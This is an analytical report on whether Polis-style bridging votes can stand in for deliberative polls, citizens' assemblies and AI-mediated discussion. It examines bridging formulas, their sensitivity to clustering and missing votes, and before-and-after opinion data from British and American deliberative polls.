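# Can Bridging Votes Stand In for Deliberation? Polis-Style Agreement Compared with Deliberative Polls, Citizens' Assemblies and AI-Mediated Discussion

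## What is being compared, and what would count as a match?

Public consultation means asking people what they want before a government, a party or a company settles a policy. Ordinary opinion polls do this with a fixed questionnaire. Two newer kinds of method try to do more. In the first, people vote on short statements on a website without talking to each other, and software looks for statements that opposing camps both support. The best-known example is Polis, an open-source web application that dates from 2012. The second uses a group chosen by lottery, called a mini-public. Its members deliberate, meaning that they learn about an issue, hear from experts, exchange reasons and may revise their views before reporting them.

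The voting method is much quicker than a mini-public and can include many more people. If it reached the conclusions a mini-public would have reached, a government could often skip the mini-public. This comparison is about outcomes, so it does not depend on whether voting on strangers' statements counts as deliberation.

### One question, two routes

A council that wanted to use Polis to consider whether 16-year-olds should be able to vote would first need a broader prompt, because yes/no questions do not suit the system. A good prompt can be as open as "What problems are you facing?", according to the system's developers in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021). The council might ask how young people should take part in elections. To start the voting, it might write some statements (short, self-contained claims or proposals), such as "The voting age should be 16" and "Schools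 should teach every pupil how elections work". Organisers prepared a median of 23 statements across the 119 Polis conversations analysed in *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026). Participants see one statement at a time and press agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but cannot reply to anyone.

The software then sorts people who voted alike into two to five opinion groups and looks for bridging statements. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines bridging as a statement's ability to win support from two opposing sides. Polis's bridging score, group-informed consensus, multiplies the estimated rates of agreement in all opinion groups. If the participants split into supporters and opponents of a lower voting age, the statement about the voting age would score badly and the one about schools might score well. The schools statement could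 do so without anyone changing their mind, and the council still would not know what to do about the voting age.

Something similar happened in Taiwan in 2015, when organisers used Polis to consult drivers, passengers and the general public about Uber. After filtering, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. Small and colleagues report that the participants formed two groups, one for Uber and one against, which disagreed about whether the company was already regulated enough. But both groups wanted fair rules and liability insurance for drivers.

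A deliberative poll would put the voting-age question to a random sample. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, devised the method in 1988. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the steps. Organisers poll the sample, send participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Small groups with trained moderators discuss the issue and draw up questions for competing experts and politicians. Participants then answer the original questionnaire again, which gives a new distribution of opinion. In a British deliberative poll on political reform in January 2010, support for a voting age of 16 rose from 40 percent to 51 percent.

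Citizens' assemblies take longer and produce written recommendations. Residents chosen by lottery learn about an issue over several meetings, with what *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes as expert input, balanced briefings and professional facilitation. They then adopt recommendations, which they usually rank by level of agreement and send to the government. These can include options that no questionnaire offered at the start. For example, an assembly on the voting age might recommend 16 for local elections only, with a review after ten years.

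In AI-mediated deliberation, a language model drafts group statements from participants' opinions and revises them after their critiques. The leading example is the Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains its steps, also using the voting age as the sample question. Each member of a small group writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. One model drafts a set of candidate statements, perhaps 32, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predictions to select the candidates that the group sees. The members rank these, criticise the winner, rank a revised set and then choose between the first winner and the revised one, all in about 15 minutes. The output is a statement, and participants in the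 original experiments endorsed these statements more than ones written by human mediators. The members never talk to one another and see each other's views only through the drafted statements.

### Three meanings of "the same result"

A ranked list of statements, a table of percentages, a set of recommendations and a drafted paragraph are different kinds of object, and one cannot simply lay them side by side. A researcher has to put the same statements to both sides, for instance by turning an assembly's recommendations into Polis statements or by asking a mini-public to rate the statements that did well on Polis. Even then, the claim that a vote "approximates" deliberation has at least three meanings:

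- The same statements come out on top.
- Support for each statement has the same level.
- The result shows what people would think after deliberating, including on points where deliberation changes their minds.

The 2010 poll is a convenient worked example because Stanford University publishes before-and-after figures for nine of the poll's proposals. Stanford selected these nine, so opinion may have shifted more on them than on the proposals it left out.

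| Proposal | Support before (%) | Support after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure of MPs' and officials' contacts with lobbyists | 89 | 59 | −30 |
| Consulting the public on MPs' pay and conditions | 72 | 62 | −10 |
| Expanding the Freedom of Information Act | 69 | 57 | −12 |
| More internal democracy in political parties | 69 | 61 | −8 |
| Direct election of mayors | 63 | 50 | −13 |
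| Scrapping the national identity card | 62 | 72 | +10 |
| Referendum on leaving the European Union | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| More powers for local government | 53 | 67 | +14 |
| Voting age of 16 | 40 | 51 | +11 |

The "before" column is roughly what an ordinary opinion poll would have reported. How well did it anticipate the "after" column?

For the first meaning, the simplest measure is how many items the top-ranked lists share. Only one proposal, consulting the public on MPs' pay, is in the top three both times. That is no better than chance, because two lists of three picked at random from nine proposals share one item on average (3 × 3 ÷ 9). Overlap needs to be corrected for chance whenever the lists are long compared with the pool of statements.

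Rank correlation compares the whole order, not only the top. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a proposal's two ranks and *n* is the number of proposals. It equals 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For the nine proposals it is about 0.15, so the initial order carried very little information about the final one.

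Testing the second meaning requires differences in percentage points. The two columns differ by about 14 points on average, ignoring signs. If the signs are kept, rises and falls partly cancel and the average is a fall of 6 points, which would make the initial poll look far more accurate than it was. Ranks can also match when levels don't. If discussion raised support for every proposal by ten points, the order would stay the same, but the initial poll would be ten points too low on every proposal.

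How small a gap must be to count as a match depends on the size of the mini-public. A random sample of 200, near the lower end for deliberative polls, has a margin of error of about 7 points, and a group of 25 has one of about 20. In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, Fishkin rejects citizens' juries as a guide to the public will partly because a jury of 25 or so is too small to test statistically whether it resembles the public or whether its changes of opinion are more than noise.

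Bridging fits the first meaning better than the second. A group-informed consensus score multiplies the agreement rates of the opinion groups, so it is not the share of participants who agree. If 80 percent of one group and 70 percent of another agree with a statement, the score is 0.56, although about three quarters of the participants agree. To compare levels, a researcher has to use the plain percentages. Even a full ranking goes beyond what Polis's developers promise, since Small and colleagues concede that it performs less well on questions that require participants to rank or prioritise options.

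### Why an ordinary poll is the baseline

A high score on any of these measures means little on its own. Gelauff found that 81.7 percent of Polis statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. When Polis voters support a recommendation that an assembly adopted, they may have supported nearly everything else too. And on a subject where discussion changes few opinions, any decent survey of initial views will match the mini-public's views after deliberation.

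So the useful comparison is with an ordinary opinion poll on the same statements. A poll needs no opinion groups or special algorithm, and it can use a random sample. Bridging adds something only if its list is closer to the deliberated list than the poll's is. The poll would have been easy to beat on the nine British proposals, since the initial poll did no better than chance on the top three, but it could be very hard to beat on other topics.

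A bridging rule and a plain vote count can rank the same statements differently. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, imagine one statement that 80 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans approve, and another that 30 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans approve. If the parties are the same size, a plain count favours the first statement, by 45 percent to 32.5 percent. A bridging rule favours the second, because its lowest support in either party is 30 percent, compared with 10 percent for the first. Neither calculation shows which statement would gain support if members of the two parties discussed them.

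There is some evidence that bridging represents the views people already hold better than a plain count does. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) applied both methods to the same votes about the right to protest, from the Remesh platform. On contested questions, bridging left fewer participants without a selected opinion they approved of. The study had no deliberated result for comparison, so it cannot show whether bridging comes closer to considered opinion, the view a person holds after deliberating.

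### What people would think

The third meaning comes from Fishkin's justification for deliberative polls. According to *Considered Opinions*, an account of deliberative polling in Britain, an ordinary poll is designed to show "what the public actually thinks", while a deliberative poll is designed to show what the public would think if it had more information and thought more earnestly. The deliberative poll's claim is counterfactual because it concerns a discussion that the public as a whole has never had.

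Fishkin (2019), in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, calls this inference both the merit and the vulnerability of the method. It has two premises: the sample must resemble the population in attitudes as well as demographics, and the conditions for discussion must be good. For good discussion, Fishkin asks for briefing materials checked by a board with opposing views, moderators who stop anyone dominating, and competing experts who answer the groups' questions. Participants give their final opinions in confidential questionnaires, which limits pressure to conform. A control group that does not deliberate helps to rule out outside events as the cause of changes in opinion. If both premises hold, the sample's final opinions represent the conclusions the whole population would reach.

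Nobody can check directly what a whole population would think after deliberating, because no whole population has done so. A deliberative poll is therefore an estimate of considered opinion and can be wrong. Revel and Pénigaud add that it still confines people to options someone else has defined. When a bridging vote and a deliberative poll disagree, the poll is better evidence of what informed people would think, but it may be the one that is wrong.

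This third kind of match can only be tested on proposals where deliberation shifted support, such as the voting age, where a majority against became a narrow majority in favour. If support stays where it was, a vote can match the result without predicting any change. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) developed a similar test for a different purpose, to judge how chatbots influence their users. In the study, 4,088 Americans talked to language models, most of them about topics from four earlier deliberative polls. The average shift on each of 65 proposals was then compared with the shift in the original poll, and the two were positively associated. There was no evidence of such an association in a control group that chatted about travel.

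Two details of that study matter for any comparison with Polis. It measured the chatbot shifts in a new sample with its own "before" questions. If it had subtracted the same initial poll from both results, any sampling error in that poll would have affected both differences and made them look related. The study also found that averages can match even when the spread of opinion does not. Opinions moved closer together in the original deliberative polls but not in the chatbot conversations.

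The best reason to think a bridging vote could anticipate such shifts, even though it contains only initial opinions, is that a statement supported by people who start from different premises does not depend on one side's premises. Hearing the other side's case should therefore reduce its support less. The British figures show how that reasoning can fail. Suppose an algorithm had split the initial sample into two opinion groups of equal size. Disclosure of lobbying had 89 percent support overall, so it would have had at least 78 percent in the less favourable group, however the sample was split. No other proposal could have had more than 72 percent in its less favourable group. Disclosure would have ranked first for bridging, but its support then fell 30 points and it finished fifth. Both sides may have shared an enthusiasm that neither had examined. Nobody ran Polis on that sample, and a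 single proposal proves little, but broad initial agreement clearly does not guarantee that a view will survive discussion.

### The claims at stake

Fishkin also argues that political equality, mass participation and deliberation are hard to achieve together. Tessler and colleagues take this trilemma as their starting point. Large votes offer equality and participation, but most voters have little reason to study the issue. Open forums combine participation with discussion, but organised or well-placed people tend to dominate them. A deliberative poll gives everyone an equal chance of selection and gives those selected time to think, though it leaves out almost the entire population.

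Polis belongs with the large votes, though its claim to equality is weaker when organisers recruit through stakeholder groups and social media, as they did in Taiwan. A gap between a Polis result and a deliberative poll may then come from who took part rather than from the lack of discussion, which is another reason to include an ordinary poll of a random sample in the comparison.

Small and colleagues, who developed Polis, subtitled their paper "Scaling Deliberation" and conclude that deliberative processes can grow beyond small groups and in-person meetings. In the same paper, they describe Polis's output more modestly, as a map for later stages of a process to use. *Integrating Polis with Citizens Assemblies*, Barry's guide from the organisation behind Polis, recommends the tool for the early and middle stages, to choose a topic or to show an assembly the range of public opinion. It warns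 that Polis cannot be used to approve a decision. Replacing an assembly with a vote would therefore go beyond the guide's advice. Revel and Pénigaud object more strongly, calling binding uses of such systems dangerously misguided.

AI developers have a particular interest in whether that step is safe, since Anthropic has used Polis and Meta has used a deliberative poll to ask the public how AI systems should behave. Voting takes far less time and staff than an assembly. Gelauff puts the median first session on Polis at about four minutes, while a mini-public needs at least a weekend, with experts and moderators.

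## How does a bridging algorithm choose its statements, and how firm is the choice?

A bridging algorithm turns a table of votes into a ranking of statements. In Polis this takes several steps, each shaped by someone's decision. The organisers write the first statements and decide which new ones to admit, and the developers made the other decisions when they wrote the code. If other reasonable decisions would have produced a different ranking, a mismatch between Polis and a citizens' assembly might come from the software rather than the lack of discussion.

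### From votes to opinion groups

The organisers' opening statements are called seeds. Under strict moderation, a statement that a participant adds stays hidden until a moderator accepts it. Without strict moderation, it appears at once, and a moderator can remove it later. Gelauff found strict moderation in 59 of the 115 conversations with a known policy. Seeds won majority agreement less often than participants' statements did (70 percent against 84 percent).

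The software stores the votes in a matrix with one row for each participant and one column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty because most people vote on only part of the list. According to Small and colleagues, Polis fills each empty cell with the average of other people's votes on that statement. It leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

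With 100 statements, every participant is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which participants differ most, and then the direction at right angles to it that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Polis keeps only these two directions, which gives a flat map where people who voted alike sit close together. In the Uber conversation in Taiwan, the first direction separated Uber's supporters from its opponents and captured 22 percent of the variance in the votes. The second seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation and captured 6.2 percent. The map on which Polis drew the two groups therefore left out more than 70 percent of the variance. Some of that was surely noise, but some may have been real disagreement about other things.

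Filling gaps with averages makes a person with few votes look like an average participant, so they land near the centre of the map. Polis compensates by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves out to twice the original distance. Small and colleagues concede that this treatment of missing votes is "somewhat ad hoc".

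K-means clustering then divides the map into opinion groups. The method places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis first forms up to 100 small clusters, mainly to keep the display fast, and then combines them into two, three, four and five groups. Polis keeps the number of groups with the best silhouette coefficient, which compares how close people are to their own group with how close they are to the others. Because new votes can change the best number back and forth, Polis switches only after the same new number has scored best four times in a row.

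The procedure always divides participants into at least two groups, even when they agree about nearly everything, so the difference between groups may be slight. In Gelauff's data, 85 of the 114 conversations with a recorded group count had exactly two groups.

### The score

For each opinion group, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement:

estimated agreement = (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

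The vote total includes passes, so a pass lowers a group's estimate as much as a disagreement does. Adding 1 to the agree votes and 2 to the total sets the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and keeps a few early votes from producing extreme values. For example, one agree vote out of one gives 2/3 instead of 1. Group-informed consensus is the product of the estimates for all the groups.

Suppose that 100 people each vote on every statement about climate policy, and the software puts 60 of them in group A and 40 in group B.

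| Statement | Agrees in A (of 60) | Agrees in B (of 40) | All agrees (of 100) | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut food waste | 54 | 34 | 88 | 55/62 × 35/42 = 0.74 |
| Subsidise rail | 45 | 26 | 71 | 46/62 × 27/42 = 0.48 |
| Lower speed limits | 48 | 12 | 60 | 49/62 × 13/42 = 0.24 |

Group A prefers lower speed limits to rail subsidies. But the speed-limit statement ranks last because only 12 members of group B support it, and multiplying the groups' support together gives it a low score.

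Now suppose the 100 people meet, hear evidence about speed limits and emissions, and discuss it. Support for lower speed limits in group B rises from 12 people to 30, and nothing else changes. The score for lower speed limits becomes 49/62 × 31/42 = 0.58, which puts it ahead of rail. Even 13 converts in group B would have been enough. The rise from 12 to 30 is plausible, since it amounts to 18 points across the whole sample and the British poll of 2010 recorded a change of 30 points.

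Bridging did no worse here than an ordinary poll. Before the discussion, the plain totals put the three statements in the same order as bridging did, and they would also have missed the change from 60 agrees to 78. The votes don't show whether the 28 members of group B who withheld their agreement had firm objections or had never thought about the subject, so no formula applied to those votes can separate the two cases.

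Multiplying the groups' agreement rates protects minorities. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a guide from the organisation behind Polis, explains that one small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if every other group supports it unanimously. But the product shrinks as groups are added. A statement with 80 percent agreement in every group scores 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five, so scores are not comparable between conversations with different numbers of groups.

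The formula also ignores group size, so it can rank a statement higher even when most of the larger group does not support it. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of 70 and 30 people and two statements, each approved by 60 people in total. The first has 60 percent approval in both groups, so the product is 0.36. The second is approved by all 30 members of the small group but only 30 of the 70 in the large one, so the product is 0.43, and Polis ranks it higher. Remesh uses a different bridging rule, scoring each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, and would rank the first statement higher, by 0.60 to 0.43.

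### Bridging on a continuous scale

Polis assigns each person to one group and treats all members of that group alike. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, instead gives each person a position on a scale. Users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate them as helpful or unhelpful. According to Blair and colleagues, the system uses past ratings to infer the raters' viewpoints and the quality of the notes, and it shows a note publicly only if people with different viewpoints found it helpful.

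The technique is matrix factorisation. It replaces a large, mostly empty table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note, chosen so that together they reproduce the known ratings as closely as possible. The developers published the model in 2022, when the system's name was Birdwatch. It predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as:

*r̂*ᵤₙ = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general level of ratings and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater tends to be. The viewpoint factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on the same scale, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, *i*ₙ, is the bridging score. It measures how helpful people find the note after the model accounts for their viewpoints.

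The model receives no labels marking raters as left or right. It starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them to reduce the sum of its squared errors and a penalty on large values. The penalty is heavier for intercepts than for viewpoint factors, so the model explains ratings by viewpoint where it can and attributes to the note only the approval that viewpoint doesn't explain.

In an invented example, *μ* is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0), and 90 percent of them are at +1 on the scale and 10 percent at −1. The first note has an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of 0.5, so its predicted rating is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 among the majority and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 among the minority. The second note has an intercept of 0.6 and a factor of 0, so its predicted rating is 0.9 in both groups. A plain average would rank the notes equally, at 0.9 each, but their bridging scores are 0.2 and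 0.6.

This approach doesn't require setting the number of groups, and it treats a moderate rater as a moderate. It shares a weakness with Polis's two-dimensional map, because a scale that captures the main division can hide others. Like Polis's score, the intercept summarises only the reactions people already have.

### Would the same votes give the same list?

The Computational Democracy Project warns that group-informed consensus "can vary significantly" with the choice of opinion groups. In the invented climate example, suppose the conversation had included more statements about life in the countryside, and the software had split the same 100 people into a mostly urban group of 70 and a mostly rural group of 30 as a result. The rail subsidy still has 71 supporters, 66 in the urban group and 5 in the rural one. Lower speed limits still have 60 supporters, 42 urban and 18 rural. The scores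 are now 0.17 for rail and 0.35 for speed limits, so their order reverses even though nobody has changed a vote on either statement.

Polis recalculates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the final grouping depends on the order of events as well as on the final votes. Gelauff recomputed the number of groups in 112 conversations from the final votes alone, without that history. The recomputed number matched the reported one in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9.

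Gelauff does not claim that the recomputed numbers are more correct, and the comparison does not show how many lists of top statements would have changed. Two calculations can find two groups but put different people in them, and the most popular statements can stay at the top even when the number of groups changes. Nobody can check this from the published data, which contain only the final state. Gelauff tried to recover the reported groups from the data and could not do so in any meaningful way. An organiser who announces that "the public falls into three groups" is reporting one of several possible outcomes.

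Blair and colleagues object to any ranking method that relies on a single division of the participants, and propose using every statement in turn to divide them. To judge a rail subsidy, one would ask how well it does among both supporters and opponents of lower speed limits, then among both supporters and opponents of cutting food waste, and so on, and average the results. They tested two scores of this kind. One takes the lower of the two groups' approval rates in each division and averages these across all divisions. The other, pairwise disagreement, counts how often each pair of people who approve a statement disagree about the other statements.

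The first test used ballots from an experiment at the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 voters could approve as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. No votes were missing. Both new scores ranked first the centrist François Bayrou, whom 47 percent of voters approved. The Polis method ranked him eleventh because of the way the clustering had divided the voters. This is a serious failure, since a bridging method should find a centrist with broad support.

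For a real Polis conversation, the same researchers used a discussion in Seattle about a minimum wage of $15, with 339 voters and 54 statements. The three formulas chose three different winners:

- Polis's formula chose a warning that customers would have to pay more and might go out less, which 59 percent approved.
- The average of the lower approval rates chose a statement that businesses should not be able to pay less than a livable wage, which 63 percent approved.
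- Pairwise disagreement chose a statement that called the policy a good if imperfect start on income inequality, which 72 percent approved.

A city council that read only the top-ranked statement would have found a worry about prices under one formula and support for higher wages under the other two. This comparison covers only first places in a single conversation, and it does not show which statement was the right choice. Still, a researcher who compares "the bridging result" with an assembly's recommendations should try more than one formula before drawing a conclusion from a mismatch.

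### Short visits and missing votes

In the Seattle conversation, participants cast only 15.7 percent of the votes they could have. Short visits of about four minutes explain much of this, and only about 8.5 percent of the participants in Gelauff's data came back after an hour or more. The true share may be higher, because Polis recognises people by a browser cookie and counts anyone who has lost it as new. In conversations that stayed open to new statements, the median participant voted on 15 percent of the statements available. People who come once and early never see what others write later, so the statements in a Polis result were not all voted on by the same people.

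An algorithm also decides which statement each person sees next. Gelauff gives the rule as:

priority = [(1 − *p*) × (1 + *E*) × *a* × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *a* and *p* are the statement's estimated rates of agreement and passing, *S* is the number of responses so far, and *E* measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map. The last factor gives new statements more weight, starting at 9 and falling to 3 after ten responses. A statement therefore gets more exposure if it is new, divisive or popular.

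This rule gives agreement more weight than disagreement. A statement with ten agree votes has an estimated agreement of 11/12, while one with ten disagree votes has 1/12. The ratio is 11, which the rule squares, so with everything else equal the next participant is 121 times as likely to see the statement that everyone agreed with. After 30 votes on each statement, the factor is 961.

Routing does not make any particular person agree with a statement, so it need not inflate the agreement rates that go into the score. But it determines how many votes each rate is based on. A proposal that the first visitors dislike may rarely be shown again, even if later visitors would have liked it. An assembly can return to an unpopular idea once members have heard the case for it, whereas routing makes a second look less likely. All statements had equal priority until January 2018, which includes the Uber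 conversation, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. Gelauff points out that the bug could serve as a natural experiment on whether routing explains why Polis statements attract so much agreement.

Missing votes can change the Polis ranking. Blair and colleagues deleted votes from the complete French data, recalculated the scores, and compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of candidates keeps its order and −1 if every pair is reversed. The Polis ranking deteriorated noticeably once fewer than half the votes remained. When the deletions imitated Polis's routing, its correlation with the original ranking fell below zero when few votes remained, while the two alternative scores stayed close to their original rankings. In the public Polis datasets the researchers consulted, the median share of votes present was 15.5 percent.

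This test was harder than a real conversation. If only 15 percent of the votes on 12 candidates remain, the average voter has fewer than two, and the rule that excludes people with fewer than seven votes would remove nearly everyone. The same share of 128 statements, the median number in Gelauff's conversations, is about 19 votes. The experiment is good evidence that averaging over many divisions is more robust than relying on one, but weaker evidence about how often real Polis rankings are wrong.

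### Should the list suit everyone, or give everyone something?

An organiser could want a short list that includes at least one statement supported by each substantial body of opinion, rather than statements that all sides can accept. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, has a condition for this called justified representation. If the list has *k* statements and there are *n* participants, any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve the same statement must include at least one person who approves something on the list.

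With 100 people and a list of two statements, the condition protects any group of 50 who share a view. In the climate example, "Cut food waste" satisfies the condition by itself, because its 88 supporters leave out only 12 people, too few to form a protected group. The other place on the list could therefore go to any statement. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, prevents this by assigning an equal share of the participants to each selected statement. No group of 50 may then share a statement that none of its members has been assigned to.

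Hafid and colleagues included both rules when they compared bridging with a plain count on the Remesh votes. They also tested a rule based only on variety and a new rule, DiverseBJR, that combines variety with balanced representation. Their main measure was the share of participants who approved none of the listed statements. On the two controversial questions, a plain count did no better than a random selection, and sometimes worse, because the most popular opinions tended to appeal to the same people. Bridging did better than the plain count but usually left more participants without a statement they approved than the representation rules did. DiverseBJR did best with lists of two or three statements. No rule was best at everything, and bridging found the single most widely acceptable statement, as it is designed to do.

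The study offers little evidence about Polis's own formula. The study's bridging rule used each statement's lowest approval rate across self-chosen political groups, from very liberal to very conservative, so it needed no clustering. The study used only two controversial questions, one with 105 participants and the other with 307, and Remesh had estimated most of the votes with a statistical model. The researchers repeated the comparison on complete votes from the Habermas Machine study, but without the bridging rule, because that dataset does not record political leanings.

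A randomised trial supports the simulation's result. Gelauff reports that Venkat (2024) presented a nationally representative sample with summaries from Polis, from a social-choice algorithm and from an algorithm that maps arguments. People felt better represented by the social-choice summary than by the Polis one. Like the share of participants left without a statement, this measures how well a summary reflects present opinion. If Polis does this poorly, its results are a doubtful basis for inferring what people would think later. The finding matters more for briefing an assembly, which requires covering the range of views, than for predicting its recommendations, which need broad support among its members.

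### Does bridging reward vagueness?

"Cut food waste" wins the invented example with 88 percent support, but it leaves open whether the government should run an advertising campaign or fine supermarkets. Critics of bridging could suspect that it wins because each side reads its own policy into the words, and that the disagreement returns when somebody has to write the rules. If so, an assembly that had to settle the details would often reject or rewrite the statements Polis ranked highest.

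*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, published in October 2026, set out to test whether ambiguity helps people agree. Its measure, DELTA, treats a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it implies in particular cases. Raters judge whether the statement permits each case and whether it prohibits it. If *x* is the average judgement that a case is permitted, on a scale from 0 to 1, the disagreement is 4*x*(1 − *x*). This is 0 when all raters are sure of the same answer, 0.36 when *x* is 0.9 and 1 when *x* is 0.5. The statement's ambiguity is the average disagreement over all the cases.

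The researchers applied DELTA to four Polis conversations, the one on Uber and three from Austria's climate assembly, using language models as raters. They took a statement's lower agreement rate in the two opinion groups as its bridging score, and report that this closely tracks Polis's score, the product of the groups' agreement rates. If vagueness helped statements bridge, ambiguous ones should have scored higher, but none of the four conversations showed a stable link in that direction, whatever minimum number of votes the researchers required. In the Austrian conversation about energy, more ambiguous statements bridged slightly less well over a range of these minimums, with rank correlations between −0.14 and −0.30.

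The results were similar for AI-mediated discussion. The researchers used statements that the Habermas Machine had drafted on eight British policy questions, keeping only groups that had included both supporters and opponents at the start. Fewer participants strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and more slightly agreed or were neutral, while the share who disagreed hardly changed. Vague wording seems to have reduced enthusiasm without winning over opponents.

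These results count against the simple form of the objection, though not decisively. The raters were simulated, and their scores correlated moderately (0.48) with human scores on the one set of texts that people also rated, 20 university speech policies. The Polis statements were machine translations from Chinese and German. A correlation across a whole conversation can also miss something unusual about the few top-ranked statements, which are the ones organisers report.

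Statements can also be easy to support for reasons other than vagueness. A demand as specific as liability insurance for Uber drivers can still fail to address the main dispute.

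## How far do opinions move in deliberative polls, and in what pattern?

A bridging ranking built from initial opinions can match a mini-public's ranking only if deliberation leaves the proposals in roughly the same order. The nine selected British proposals did not stay in roughly the same order. Two American deliberative polls with fuller figures give a better idea of how often proposals do.

### America in One Room, 2019

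In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The research organisation NORC recruited both the participants and a control group of 844 people from a nationally representative panel. The control group answered essentially the same questionnaires without deliberating. Both groups rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The control group's ratings hardly changed.

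The researchers focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. To qualify, a proposal had to have at least 15 percent of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans at the other, and most of each party had to be on the same side as its extreme members. The table gives average ratings for some of the proposals whose ratings changed most and least.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
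|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bond for every newborn child | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 |
| Undocumented immigrants must go home before applying to live in the US | 3.30 | 2.44 | 7.90 | 5.32 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 | 8.56 | 4.24 | 6.15 |
| Cut the corporate tax rate | 2.50 | 1.57 | 5.77 | 3.45 |
| Minimum wage of $15 an hour | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 |
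| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 | 1.84 | 7.52 | 5.72 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 3.33 | 3.27 | 5.66 | 5.42 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 | 6.49 | 4.61 | 4.58 |

Some of these shifts were about 40 percentage points. Among Democrats, who worried about the cost of several of their party's programmes, support for the "baby bonds" for newborns fell from 62 percent to 21 percent. Among Republicans, support fell from 79 percent to 40 percent for sending undocumented immigrants home first, and rose from 23 percent to 62 percent for the trade agreement. The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals.

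The order of the proposals was much more stable than the ratings. If the 26 proposals are ranked by the average of the two parties' ratings, the Spearman correlation between the orders before and after deliberation is about 0.84. A simple bridging rule, which scores each proposal by its rating in the less favourable party, gives about 0.88. The initial bridging scores predicted the final bridging order better than the initial averages did (0.88 against 0.75), but had no advantage in predicting the final order by average (0.82 against 0.84).

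But the initial ratings would have badly misled anyone looking for common ground. Before the weekend, none of the 26 proposals had an average above the midpoint in both parties. Afterwards six did:

- more visas for low-skilled workers
- DACA, which protects people brought to the country illegally as children
- the trade agreement
- health insurance subsidies for more of the middle class
- a requirement for Congress to approve combat missions
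- taxes or other market incentives to cut emissions

All six had ranked in the top eight under the bridging rule. An initial vote would have produced a good shortlist, but it would also have shown one party opposed to everything on it.

These correlations probably make voting look like a better substitute for deliberation than it is. The same people gave both sets of ratings, so any oddity in the sample affected both, whereas Polis users and a mini-public are different people. The 26 proposals also exclude the 21 on which the parties began less divided, and a bridging algorithm would select most of its proposals from those 21.

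### Pennsylvania, 2025

A more recent poll in the same series lets us check proposals of both kinds. In June 2025, 175 registered voters from Pennsylvania met in Philadelphia for a long weekend, and 502 others formed a control group. The questionnaire covered 65 proposals, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*. The results summary, the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025), gives overall support before and after the weekend for 32 of them. The table shows the percentages for seven of those.

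| Proposal | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan forgiveness for health workers in underserved areas | 83 → 94 | 93 → 100 | 72 → 89 |
| System for reporting free speech violations on campus | 79 → 63 | 84 → 68 | 74 → 57 |
| Grants for community land trusts | 66 → 44 | 81 → 55 | 54 → 44 |
| Early voting in person | 61 → 71 | 80 → 86 | 43 → 57 |
| Baby bonds | 45 → 34 | 57 → 50 | 32 → 18 |
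| Military support for Taiwan if China invades | 35 → 69 | 30 → 69 | 42 → 72 |
| More visas for low-skilled workers | 25 → 50 | 41 → 69 | 9 → 29 |

Across the 32 proposals, support moved an average of 11 points in either direction. It rose above 50 percent for four proposals and fell below 50 percent for two. Yet the rank correlation between support before and after deliberation is about 0.83, close to the figure for 2019.

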